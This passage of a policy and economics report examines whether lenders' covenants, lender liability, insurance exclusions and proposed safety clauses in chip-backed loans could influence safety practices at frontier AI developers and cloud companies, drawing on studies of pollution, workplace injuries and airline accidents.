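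Another study involves separate financing companies like those that own many AI chips. Some US states passed laws that made it harder for a bankruptcy court to take back assets a company had moved into a separate financing company, so lenders could rely on those assets more safely and companies could borrow more easily. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found that companies covered by the laws reduced their toxic emissions, and that those using separate financing companies reduced them more. Because only some states passed such laws, other changes in those states could explain part of the result.

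#### Airlines

Airline crashes resemble an AI disaster more closely than factory injuries do, because they are rare and can kill many customers at once. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines, particularly small ones, had more accidents and more incidents (the industry's term for less serious events). This is a correlation, and poor management could cause both low profits and accidents.

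A later study by Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found a different pattern among 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An airline's chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% by which it missed or beat its profit goal. The risk was highest close to the goal, where a small saving could decide whether managers reached it.

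The two airline studies' findings conflict on companies in deep financial trouble. Rose's result implies that they are the most dangerous, while Madsen's implies that they are safer than those just short of their goal. The studies cover different periods, and Rose measured finances by profitability while Madsen used the distance from a goal. An airline that always makes little money can still be close to its goal.

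If Madsen is right, covenants could affect safety even when no borrower breaks them, because a covenant also sets a financial goal. In the earlier example based on CoreWeave's loan, extra spending on security was enough to break the covenant, so a borrower that wanted to stay above the covenant's threshold would have a reason to postpone that spending. Chatterjee and colleagues' comparison could then understate the harm covenants do, because some of the companies just above the threshold would have cut safety to stay there.

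### When lenders could be liable for polluted land

The best evidence about making lenders pay for harm comes from American law on polluted land. The 1980 Superfund law allows the government to charge cleanup costs to a site's owners and operators, among others. A lender that takes land as collateral can look like an owner, so the law exempted lenders that held the land only to secure a loan and took no part in managing it. The law did not make clear what counted as taking part, and Burcat, Shorey and colleagues (1991) noted in *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability* that courts disagreed about what a creditor had to do to become liable.

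The decision that most alarmed lenders was *United States v. Fleet Factors* in 1990. Fleet had lent money to a cloth-printing company in Georgia that went bankrupt and left drums of toxic chemicals at its plant. A federal appeals court said that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's financial management to be able to influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste, even if it never used that influence.

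This rule gave lenders a reason to check that borrowers handled waste properly, but also a reason to keep their distance, because close involvement in a borrower's affairs might make them liable. Lenders could also protect themselves by refusing to lend to anyone who might pollute. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *Managing Lender Liability* (2025), a law firm's history of the subject, quotes a warning that banks would become reluctant to lend even to companies without obvious environmental problems.

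The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule in 1992 to protect lenders from liability for cleaning up borrowers' sites, but a court struck it down two years later. Congress then put essentially the same protection into a law that President Clinton signed on 30 September 1996, according to Riker Danzig's *Federal Environmental Law Amended to Codify Lender Protections* (2016). Under that law, a lender becomes liable only if it takes part in managing the site, not merely because it could influence the borrower. A lender can also require a borrower to obey environmental law, and check that it does, without becoming liable.

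#### What borrowers did after the 1996 act

*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) tested whether lenders' fear of cleanup costs had led borrowers to pollute less. If it had, pollution should have risen once the 1996 act removed that fear. Using data from the EPA and the Census Bureau, the study compared the change in pollution after 1996 at companies whose lenders had gained protection with the change at other companies.

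The companies whose lenders had gained protection released more pollution at their sites, and their violations of environmental rules rose by 17.54% relative to the other group. The effect was stronger among companies close to bankruptcy or with high environmental risks. The 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* reports that investment in pollution-control technology fell by 14.7%, with only small effects on production and employment. It also finds that lenders facing a higher risk of liability charged more for loans, which gave borrowers a financial reason to clean up.

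This method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if Congress had not passed the act. This is hard to check, and the number of recorded violations could also have changed because regulators inspected one group more or less often. But the fall in pollution-control investment doesn't depend on inspections, and it supports the same conclusion.

Bellon's result goes against Pitchford's model, in which lender liability can increase accidents. Lenders to polluting companies may have avoided this problem because they could see enough of what the borrowers were doing. A bank can send an engineer to test the soil before it lends, and can make cleanup a condition of the loan.

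In the later *Apex Oil* case (2009), a federal appeals court decided that a company could not escape certain cleanup duties through bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) explains that, after the ruling, money from a bankrupt company went to the cleanup before it went to lenders. Lenders to polluting companies close to bankruptcy therefore had more reason to press for lower emissions. Unlike lenders under *Fleet Factors*, these lenders could lose only what they had lent.

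Lenders may also learn from trouble at one borrower and apply the lesson to others. Dai, Landsman and Peng (2024), in *Spillover Effects of Environmental Enforcement Actions through Private Lending*, found that after the EPA took action against one company, other companies with the same lender significantly reduced their toxic releases compared with companies whose lenders had no such experience. They attribute this to closer monitoring by the lender. The EPA's action may instead have frightened the other companies directly, if a lender's customers tend to be in the same industries.

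### When parent companies escaped the cleanup bill

Parent companies, like lenders, can influence a polluting company. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling gave parents new protection in parts of the country where lower courts had made them pay more readily, but it changed little where courts already applied a similarly strict standard.

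*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used this difference to compare plants before and after the ruling. Where parent companies gained protection, their subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% relative to plants elsewhere. The plants did not produce more, so the rise probably came from spending less on pollution control. Sussman's response to the paper, *Discussion* (2019), describes the research as careful and puts the fall in production-related pollution control at 15% to 17%.

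The increase in emissions came from less solvent subsidiaries, according to Akey and Appel's presentation of the study. Shavell's theory would predict this, because a parent's protection from liability matters most when the subsidiary cannot pay for its own pollution.

The comparison depends on the regions changing in similar ways if there had been no ruling. It also concerns parent companies, which own their subsidiaries and can give them orders, whereas a lender has to work through a contract. Lender liability might therefore have a smaller effect than parent liability, although Bellon's results suggest that its effect is not negligible.

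Parent liability is more directly useful in AI than the pollution studies might suggest, because a developer could limit what victims collect by putting its most dangerous work into a poorly funded subsidiary. The separate financing companies described earlier shield only the chips, not the developer that trains the model.

### Where the studies conflict

Chatterjee and colleagues found that pressure from lenders made workplaces more dangerous, but Bellon found that lenders' fear of liability made land cleaner. The results probably differ because the two harms cost lenders different amounts. Companies in the workplace study paid an average of only $5,591 a year in safety penalties and had an average market value of about $1 billion, so preventing those penalties would have done almost nothing to make a loan safer. Cleaning up polluted land can cost more than the land is worth, so a lender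 that became liable could lose more than its collateral.

Studies of how separate companies affect pollution also reached different results. Gong and Wang found less pollution when lenders could rely on assets in separate financing companies, while Akey and Appel found more pollution when parent companies could leave cleanup costs with their subsidiaries. Both results can be right because moving assets into a separate company can free up money for precautions by making borrowing cheaper, but it can also weaken the reason to take precautions by putting the assets out of victims' reach.

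The findings on company value are harder to reconcile. Nini and colleagues found that after a breach, shareholders earned about 5% a year more than the risk would justify, and they credit the lenders' intervention. But if breaches also cause injuries, and injuries reduce a company's value as Cohn and Wardlaw found, shareholders should lose something too. Lenders may prevent enough wasteful spending to outweigh that loss, or the cost of the injuries may appear only later.

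Most of the studies found larger effects at weak companies, such as those with heavy debts, those close to bankruptcy, insolvent or nearly insolvent subsidiaries and, in Rose's study, small airlines. The findings are therefore more relevant to a heavily indebted cloud company such as CoreWeave, or to a small developer that relies on repeated loans, than to a developer as rich as Anthropic.

### How far the results apply to AI

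The harms in these studies happen often, and government agencies record them. A catastrophe caused by AI would be very different.

| | Workplace injuries | Pollution | Catastrophic harm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often it happens | Every day | Every day | Never so far |
| Who measures it | The federal workplace safety agency | The EPA | No agency has anything to count |
| What it costs the company | Penalties, compensation and lost work | Pollution control, penalties and cleanup | Everything it owns, but no more |
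| What it can cost a lender | Usually nothing | Part of the loan, or more if the lender is liable | The loan, unless collateral or a guarantee covers it |

A study like the one on workplace safety could not detect a change in the risk of catastrophe, because catastrophes would be too rare. If five frontier developers each had a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, together they would cause one every 200 years on average. Researchers would need about 800 catastrophes to detect a 22% difference in risk between developers under pressure from lenders and other developers. Chatterjee and colleagues had roughly 1,850 safety violations to study, judging by the averages they report.

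Researchers could instead count smaller AI incidents, such as stolen model weights or models that helped criminals. But the frequency of small incidents may be a poor measure of the risk of a catastrophe. A company can prevent embarrassing failures that would lose it customers while neglecting a danger that has never cost anyone money. The studies of factories do not show whether lenders' influence on common harms extends to rare ones.

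Lenders probably reduce investment at AI companies too, at least at those that break a covenant, but the effect on safety could be quite different. A factory that cuts investment may postpone replacing a dangerous machine, while an AI developer may buy fewer chips and train a less powerful model. If the most powerful models are the most dangerous, pressure from lenders could reduce the risk even if safety never came up in the negotiations. A 13% cut in SpaceX's capital spending for the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $2.5 billion, though some of that could have come from rockets instead of chips. The companies in these studies were also far smaller. The average loan in Chava and Roberts's larger sample was $139 million, while SpaceX's bridge loan was $20 billion.

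The same pressure could fall on safety research. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a study by Chava, Nanda and Xiao in which companies spent less on research after a breach without becoming less innovative. Economists often measure innovation by counting patents. A developer that cut its research on preventing harm might lose few patents and no customers, so a lender looking at its results would see only a saving. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* used plant-level data and found that after a breach, companies cut jobs and investment mainly in their less productive units and those outside their main business. A lender might well put a safety team that earns no revenue in the same category.

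Lender liability would be harder to copy. Polluted land stays polluted when a lender seizes it, so the lender has a reason to investigate before accepting it as collateral. By contrast, a lender that repossesses chips from a reckless AI developer can lease them to someone else the next day without losing rent because of the models they trained.

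## Whether a loan could carry safety conditions

Lenders have sometimes asked borrowers to protect outsiders even when repayment did not clearly depend on it. The best-studied examples are environmental: the Equator Principles, which govern how banks finance large projects, and sustainability-linked loans, whose interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets a target.

### The Equator Principles

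Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in 2003, after environmental campaigners had spent years criticising American banks over the projects they financed. Banks that sign up apply the principles to any new project finance deal for a project costing $10 million or more, in any industry, according to the Equator Principles website. The borrower must assess the harm the project could do to people and the environment, and must promise in the loan contract to obey the relevant laws "in all material respects". This promise is stricter than the equivalent one in CoreWeave's loan. If the borrower breaks it, the bank first works with the borrower on a remedy, and can call an event of default if a grace period runs out, according to Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 8*.

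A data centre could fall under these rules, but they cover the effects of building and running a project, not what a tenant's model does once it is on the internet. They also require less in rich countries such as the United States, which the banks treat as a "designated country" whose own laws they presume to be strong enough.

*The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices* (environmental, social and governance), by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, provides the best evidence that the principles had an effect. Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan adopted the principles at different times between 2003 and 2006. The study compared how each bank's ordinary corporate loans changed after adoption with loans from banks that had not adopted the principles. The adopters' loans became about 19 percentage points more likely to contain an environmental covenant, and the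 spread on them fell by about 0.45 percentage points. Borrowers' emissions scores were 8 points higher on a 100-point scale.

The emissions result is the one that matters for AI, but it is the least certain, because cleaner companies may simply have moved to the adopting banks. When Amiram and colleagues compared the same borrowers over time, the spread fell by less, between 0.20 and 0.35 points, so part of the original difference probably came from a change in who was borrowing. They did not report the same comparison for emissions. Power and Tandja-M. (2025), in *The impact of equator principles on project loans*, also found lower spreads for borrowers from adopting banks, which at least suggests that the conditions don't make loans more expensive.

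In *Can PF lenders truly influence ESG compliance?*, a consultant's account of negotiating project loans, Mazurek (2022), however, recalls lenders who asked for a continuing promise to follow the principles, knowing that the borrower would refuse, so that they could drop the request in exchange for a term they valued more.

The four American banks in the study have since left the Equator Principles, and three of them later lent to SpaceX. All four told Reuters that the principles would continue to inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BofA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*). Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* links the departures to changes in the group's governance and membership rules.

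### Loans whose interest rate depends on a target

A borrower can use a sustainability-linked loan for any purpose, but the interest rate falls if the borrower meets a target and may rise if the borrower misses it. Some targets concern safety. In 2019, Johnson Controls, which makes building equipment, agreed to a loan whose interest rate depended on employee injuries as well as the company's emissions.

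Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *ESG Lending*, studied 1,831 of these loans, worth $989 billion, from 2016 to 2021. They could find no public information about a measurable target for 37% of the loans. The borrowers on those loans had good ESG scores beforehand, but their scores then fell by 2.5 to 3 points relative to other companies. Borrowers with public targets mostly kept their good scores without clearly improving them. Kim and colleagues conclude that borrowers without public targets wanted the ESG label, while those with public targets wanted to certify what they were already doing.

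The rate changes were too small to do much else. The interest rate on a loan to the packaging company Crown moved by 0.025 percentage points for each step in its sustainability rating, whereas a one-step fall in HP's credit rating would have raised the rate on one of its loans by 0.125 points. In European leveraged loans, the total adjustment settled between 0.075 and 0.10 points up or down in 2022, according to Reorg (2023). Fees made these loans 0.08 to 0.18 points more expensive overall than similar ones, so a borrower like Crown could meet every target and still lose money.

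Sustainability-linked loans also had weak targets. Auzepy, Bannier and Martin (2023), in *Are sustainability-linked loans designed to effectively incentivize corporate sustainability?*, found that 42% of the loans in their sample used measures with no material bearing on the borrower's finances, and only 15% clearly compared the target with an outside benchmark. Half had an independent check at least once a year. The borrowers' ESG scores did not change significantly.

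However, Dursun-de Neef, Ongena and Tsonkova found that scores improved among European borrowers. In *Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, Du, Harford and Shin (2026) acknowledge this result. They found that banks gave sustainability-linked loans to companies that were already safer, which explains most of the borrowers' lower default rate. The market has shrunk since 2021. GlobalCapital's *How sustainability-linked loans went wrong* notes that many companies had attached targets to credit lines they weren't using, so a change in the interest rate cost them nothing.

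A safety-linked loan to an AI developer would need a measure of the developer's safety. The loan industry's *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) recommend at least three years of past results where feasible, which is a long time in AI. One candidate is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades developers on areas such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

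If SpaceX's full $20 billion bridge loan had carried a penalty of 0.10 percentage points for that fall, SpaceX would have paid an extra $20 million a year, which is trivial beside its capital spending. The earlier example of a 90-day wait at Anthropic involved $750 million of idle computing. To match that amount, the interest rate on a fully drawn $15 billion credit line would have to move by five percentage points for a year, fifty times the usual maximum.

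### Insurance that leaves out AI

Loan agreements commonly require the borrower to buy insurance, as CoreWeave's does. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect the borrower, so a lender could in principle leave safety supervision to the insurer.

Insurers are moving away from covering AI harms. In 2026 the company that writes the standard forms for American liability policies offered three optional exclusions for generative AI (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professionals, that applies to almost any use or development of AI. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests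 for AI exclusions, according to the industry commentary *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026). It is unclear how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. In July one of the people who wrote the standard exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

These exclusions affect lenders' collateral less because they apply to liability, and a fire in a data centre is claimed on property insurance. Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) adds that cyber and property policies may still cover some losses caused by AI.

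If a borrower's liability policy excludes AI, the borrower has to pay the costs of a lawsuit over a harmful model from cash that would otherwise repay the loan. This gives lenders somewhat more reason to care about the model's safety, but they lose the benefit of the insurer's inspections. Requiring only the cover that similar companies usually carry would not help, because once most other policies exclude AI, the borrower could comply with a policy that excludes it too.

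### Proposals for AI terms in debt

There seems to be no public example of a lender or investor group making a frontier developer's safety practices a condition of a loan, though private agreements could contain such a condition. LexisNexis' *New AI Provisions in Credit Agreements Tracker!* (2025) records that some borrowers and lenders have begun to add AI clauses, including general AI covenants, but that description covers any company that uses AI.

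Law firms have come closest to recommending such terms. *Lenders Beware* (2026), a Goulston & Storrs article in the National Law Review, suggests that lenders consider requiring "reasonable AI governance frameworks" and reports of material model failures, and ask borrowers to confirm that they know of no misuse of their models. These would be real safety terms if a bank put them in a developer's credit line. But the firm recommends them to protect repayment and doesn't expect them to become standard soon. Sidley's *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025) gave advice on adapting financial covenants to companies with unpredictable revenue.

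The most developed scholarly proposal is for a different kind of debt, the catastrophe bond. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a version for AI, modelled on the bonds insurers use for hurricanes. Investors' money would be held in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI disaster happened, the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. The coupon would rise or fall with an independent index of the developer's safety practices.

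Unlike an ordinary loan, such a bond would make investors lose money because of the disaster itself, even if the developer stayed solvent. The article estimates coupons of 10% to 14% and initial cover of $350 million to $500 million across five developers. That cover is small compared with the harm an extreme disaster could cause, and a premium of about $10 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with Anthropic's income. The index also doesn't exist yet.

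### An illustrative clause

A cash trap may suit a safety condition better than a small change in the interest rate, because it holds back a large sum without ending the loan. The clause below is an invented example for a chip-backed loan like CoreWeave's.

A loan to a company whose main customer is an AI developer could, for example, require the borrower to include safety conditions in its contract with that customer. The contract would require the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing severe risks from its most capable models, give an approved evaluator adequate access to each of those models at least 30 days before release, and report every serious incident to the evaluator within 72 hours of discovering it. Every six months, the evaluator would certify to the lenders whether the developer had met these conditions. If the evaluator certified a failure that the developer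 did not correct within 30 days, cash otherwise payable to the borrower's parent would stay in a blocked account until the evaluator certified that the failure had ended. A serious incident would not itself count as a failure, and a failure would not be a default or an event of default.

#### Checking compliance

Lenders could not check any of this themselves, and CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI bars CoreWeave from looking at OpenAI's data, so the clause depends on an outside evaluator. Lenders already rely on outside experts for technical questions, and CoreWeave's loan provides for a technical adviser. However, an evaluator that the developer picks and pays has reason to be lenient, and lenders may pick one that knows more about buildings than about AI models. Few organisations can test frontier models well, and a developer might object to sharing secrets with one that also works for its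 rivals.

Publishing a framework is the easiest of the three duties to check and the least demanding. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Like many sustainability targets, this duty would mostly require what borrowers' customers already do. A developer could also weaken its framework and still comply. Lenders could hold it to the version in force at signing, but a framework written in 2026 would be a poor guide to the models of 2031.

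Access for evaluators would be harder to fake, but a clause requiring it wouldn't stop a release. A developer could give the evaluator access, receive a damning report and put the model on sale the next day. A lender could ask for a right to block releases, but few developers would sign a computing contract that gave this right to the provider's lender.

#### Whether the trap would hurt the right company

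In the earlier example, the trap would withhold $110 million a quarter from CoreWeave, even though the developer had broken the rule. CoreWeave would eventually get the cash, so its loss would be the cost of the delay. At the 17.9% yield on its unsecured notes, waiting a year for one quarter's $110 million would cost it about $20 million. The developer would lose nothing unless its contract required it to compensate CoreWeave, so the clause depends on that extra term.

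Lenders would have less reason to waive this breach than an ordinary one. A default may force them to seize chips in a bad market, while a cash trap only adds to their security. They might even welcome a failure, which is a good reason to let the evaluator decide when one has happened. But if the trap left CoreWeave without enough money to run its data centres, the lenders would want to release the cash even if the evaluator objected. Requiring the evaluator's consent would prevent them from quietly waiving the breach, though lenders rarely like to give an outsider a veto over their loan.

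#### Whether developers would hide incidents

This clause penalizes developers only for failing to report incidents, because penalizing the incidents themselves would discourage developers from looking for them. But that may not be enough to make developers report. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and that hiding it carries a one-in-five chance of discovery, after which the developer must pay CoreWeave $20 million. Hiding it would then cost $4 million on average. Reporting would be less expensive than hiding only if the reports stayed confidential or the penalty were far larger. Under the clause, reports therefore go to the evaluator and not to the lenders, who might sell the loan on the news.

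#### Whether borrowers could go elsewhere

A cloud company could look for a lender that didn't require the clause, and a developer could rent from a cloud company whose lenders had never asked for it. Hwang, Nili and McClane (2024), in *The Lost Promise of Private Ordering*, found that loan covenants in general had become fewer and thinner over the previous decade, which is largely the opposite of what a new safety clause would need. A theoretical paper, *Financial Market Structure for ESG Integration* (2024), argues that competition between lenders can make the problem worse by preventing those who care about such conditions from raising standards across the market.

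Lenders could try to act together, as the Equator banks did. Four banks accounted for 69% of the loan transactions in Amiram and colleagues' database between 2001 and 2007, so a few adopters can reach most borrowers. But competition law limits what lenders may agree to. Under the Equator Principles, each bank must decide its own terms and may not join a collective boycott of a client.

Even in the tight market of autumn 2026, a lender that wanted a safety clause would have had to give up some of the financial protection it was asking for.

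### A developer's credit line or a cloud company's loan

If a bank lent to the developer itself, the developer would take on the same duties directly, and the bank could ask it for documents that CoreWeave has no right to see. But a cash trap makes little sense for a whole company, so the bank would have to refuse further lending or restrict dividends instead. Anthropic could respond by closing its credit line, unlike a smaller developer that depended on the money.

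A chip lease that the developer signs itself combines a direct promise with something the developer badly needs.

| | Developer's credit line | Cloud company's loan | Developer's chip lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The developer | The cloud company, on its customer's behalf | The developer |
| What the financier can hold back | Further borrowing | Cash due to the cloud company | The next batch of chips |
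| How the developer can escape | Repay the loan | Rent from another cloud company | Find other chips, while still paying for those delivered |

The lenders financing Anthropic's Google chips release the money in about 16 stages. If the loan required a safety certificate from an evaluator at each stage, the lenders could withhold each payment until they had one, before Anthropic received the equipment. Broadcom, which backs most of the debt, would probably oppose any condition that could delay its sales. After the last batch arrived, the lenders could enforce the condition only by taking back working chips while Anthropic was still paying rent on them.

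### Lenders or regulators

The case for safety terms in loans is that they can take effect before a law does, and in places where no law applies. A contract can bind a developer's conduct abroad, and lenders and borrowers can revise it in weeks. The rise in environmental covenants after 2003 shows that a bank's policy can change what its borrowers sign. Even an imperfect clause would give someone outside the developer a right to be told about serious incidents.

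However, lenders would be choosing safety rules for the public without its mandate, and they would lose little if they chose badly. Experience with sustainability-linked debt suggests that many would choose rules that are easy to meet. A weak clause could do harm if customers or politicians took it as proof of safety. Kim and colleagues think that an empty sustainability label similarly replaced real effort at some borrowers. Regulators also have authority over developers that don't need to borrow, and can order them to withdraw a model.

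Regulators do not have an established way to measure AI danger either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because it explains how those rules would override others in far more detail than how danger would be measured or who would assess it. Anthropic has proposed government testing modelled on aviation. Institutions that measure and assess danger will supply most of what a loan clause needs, which is a reason to build public ones first and let lenders use their results.

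### How a law could reach a loan

Nearly every loan already requires the borrower to obey the law, so once a law sets safety duties, lenders have a reason to care about them even without a special clause. *Environmental Covenants and Lenders’ Economic Incentives*, by Dai, Macciocchi and Morris, explains when lenders go beyond that general requirement. Lenders may not care about pollution that the borrower never has to pay for, and ordinary loan terms are enough when it pays promptly, because the cost shows up in its accounts. Lenders want specific environmental clauses when payment is certain but delayed, because the borrower can then save money now and leave a debt that may rank ahead of theirs.

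Regulatory enforcement seems to make environmental covenants more common in loans. A study by Choy and colleagues, summarised by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found at least one such covenant in 42% of loans. Heavily polluting borrowers were more likely to have one where regulators inspected and punished more often. But a study by Demerjian and colleagues found that regulation replaced lenders' monitoring, so the effect of regulation on lenders is not settled. In Van Tassel's model, from *Debt structure and environmental compliance*, lenders add to the regulator's efforts only above a minimum level of enforcement. That minimum rises with the size of the harm, so it would be very high for catastrophic harm from AI.

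The first frontier AI laws contain duties much like those in the illustrative clause. California's law, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. As enacted, California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer much more, up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

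With debt of $36 billion and yearly earnings of $10 billion, a borrower on SpaceX's bridge-loan terms would reach its debt limit if its earnings fell by $400 million, which equals 400 of California's largest fines. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be about $900 million if applied to the revenue of SpaceX's AI and computing business alone, at its rate in the September quarter. That would be enough to break the covenant unless the loan's definition of earnings left fines out. A bank with that loan would therefore have good reason to ask whether the developer was meeting its European duties.

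An EU fine of 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $2 billion, or 1.6% of its cash, so its banks could still ignore the risk. CoreWeave's lenders would be even less exposed, because the fine would fall on CoreWeave's customer. The EU can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would worry all these lenders more than a fine because it could stop the sales that pay for the chips.

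Lenders could also remove the financial threshold for violations of frontier AI laws, so that any serious violation would breach the loan agreement, however small the fine. Citigroup and JPMorgan sought something similar for American chip rules in the Bridge loan, where a violation threatened the banks as well as the borrower. But no frontier AI law yet puts a bank at risk over the models its borrower's customer trains.
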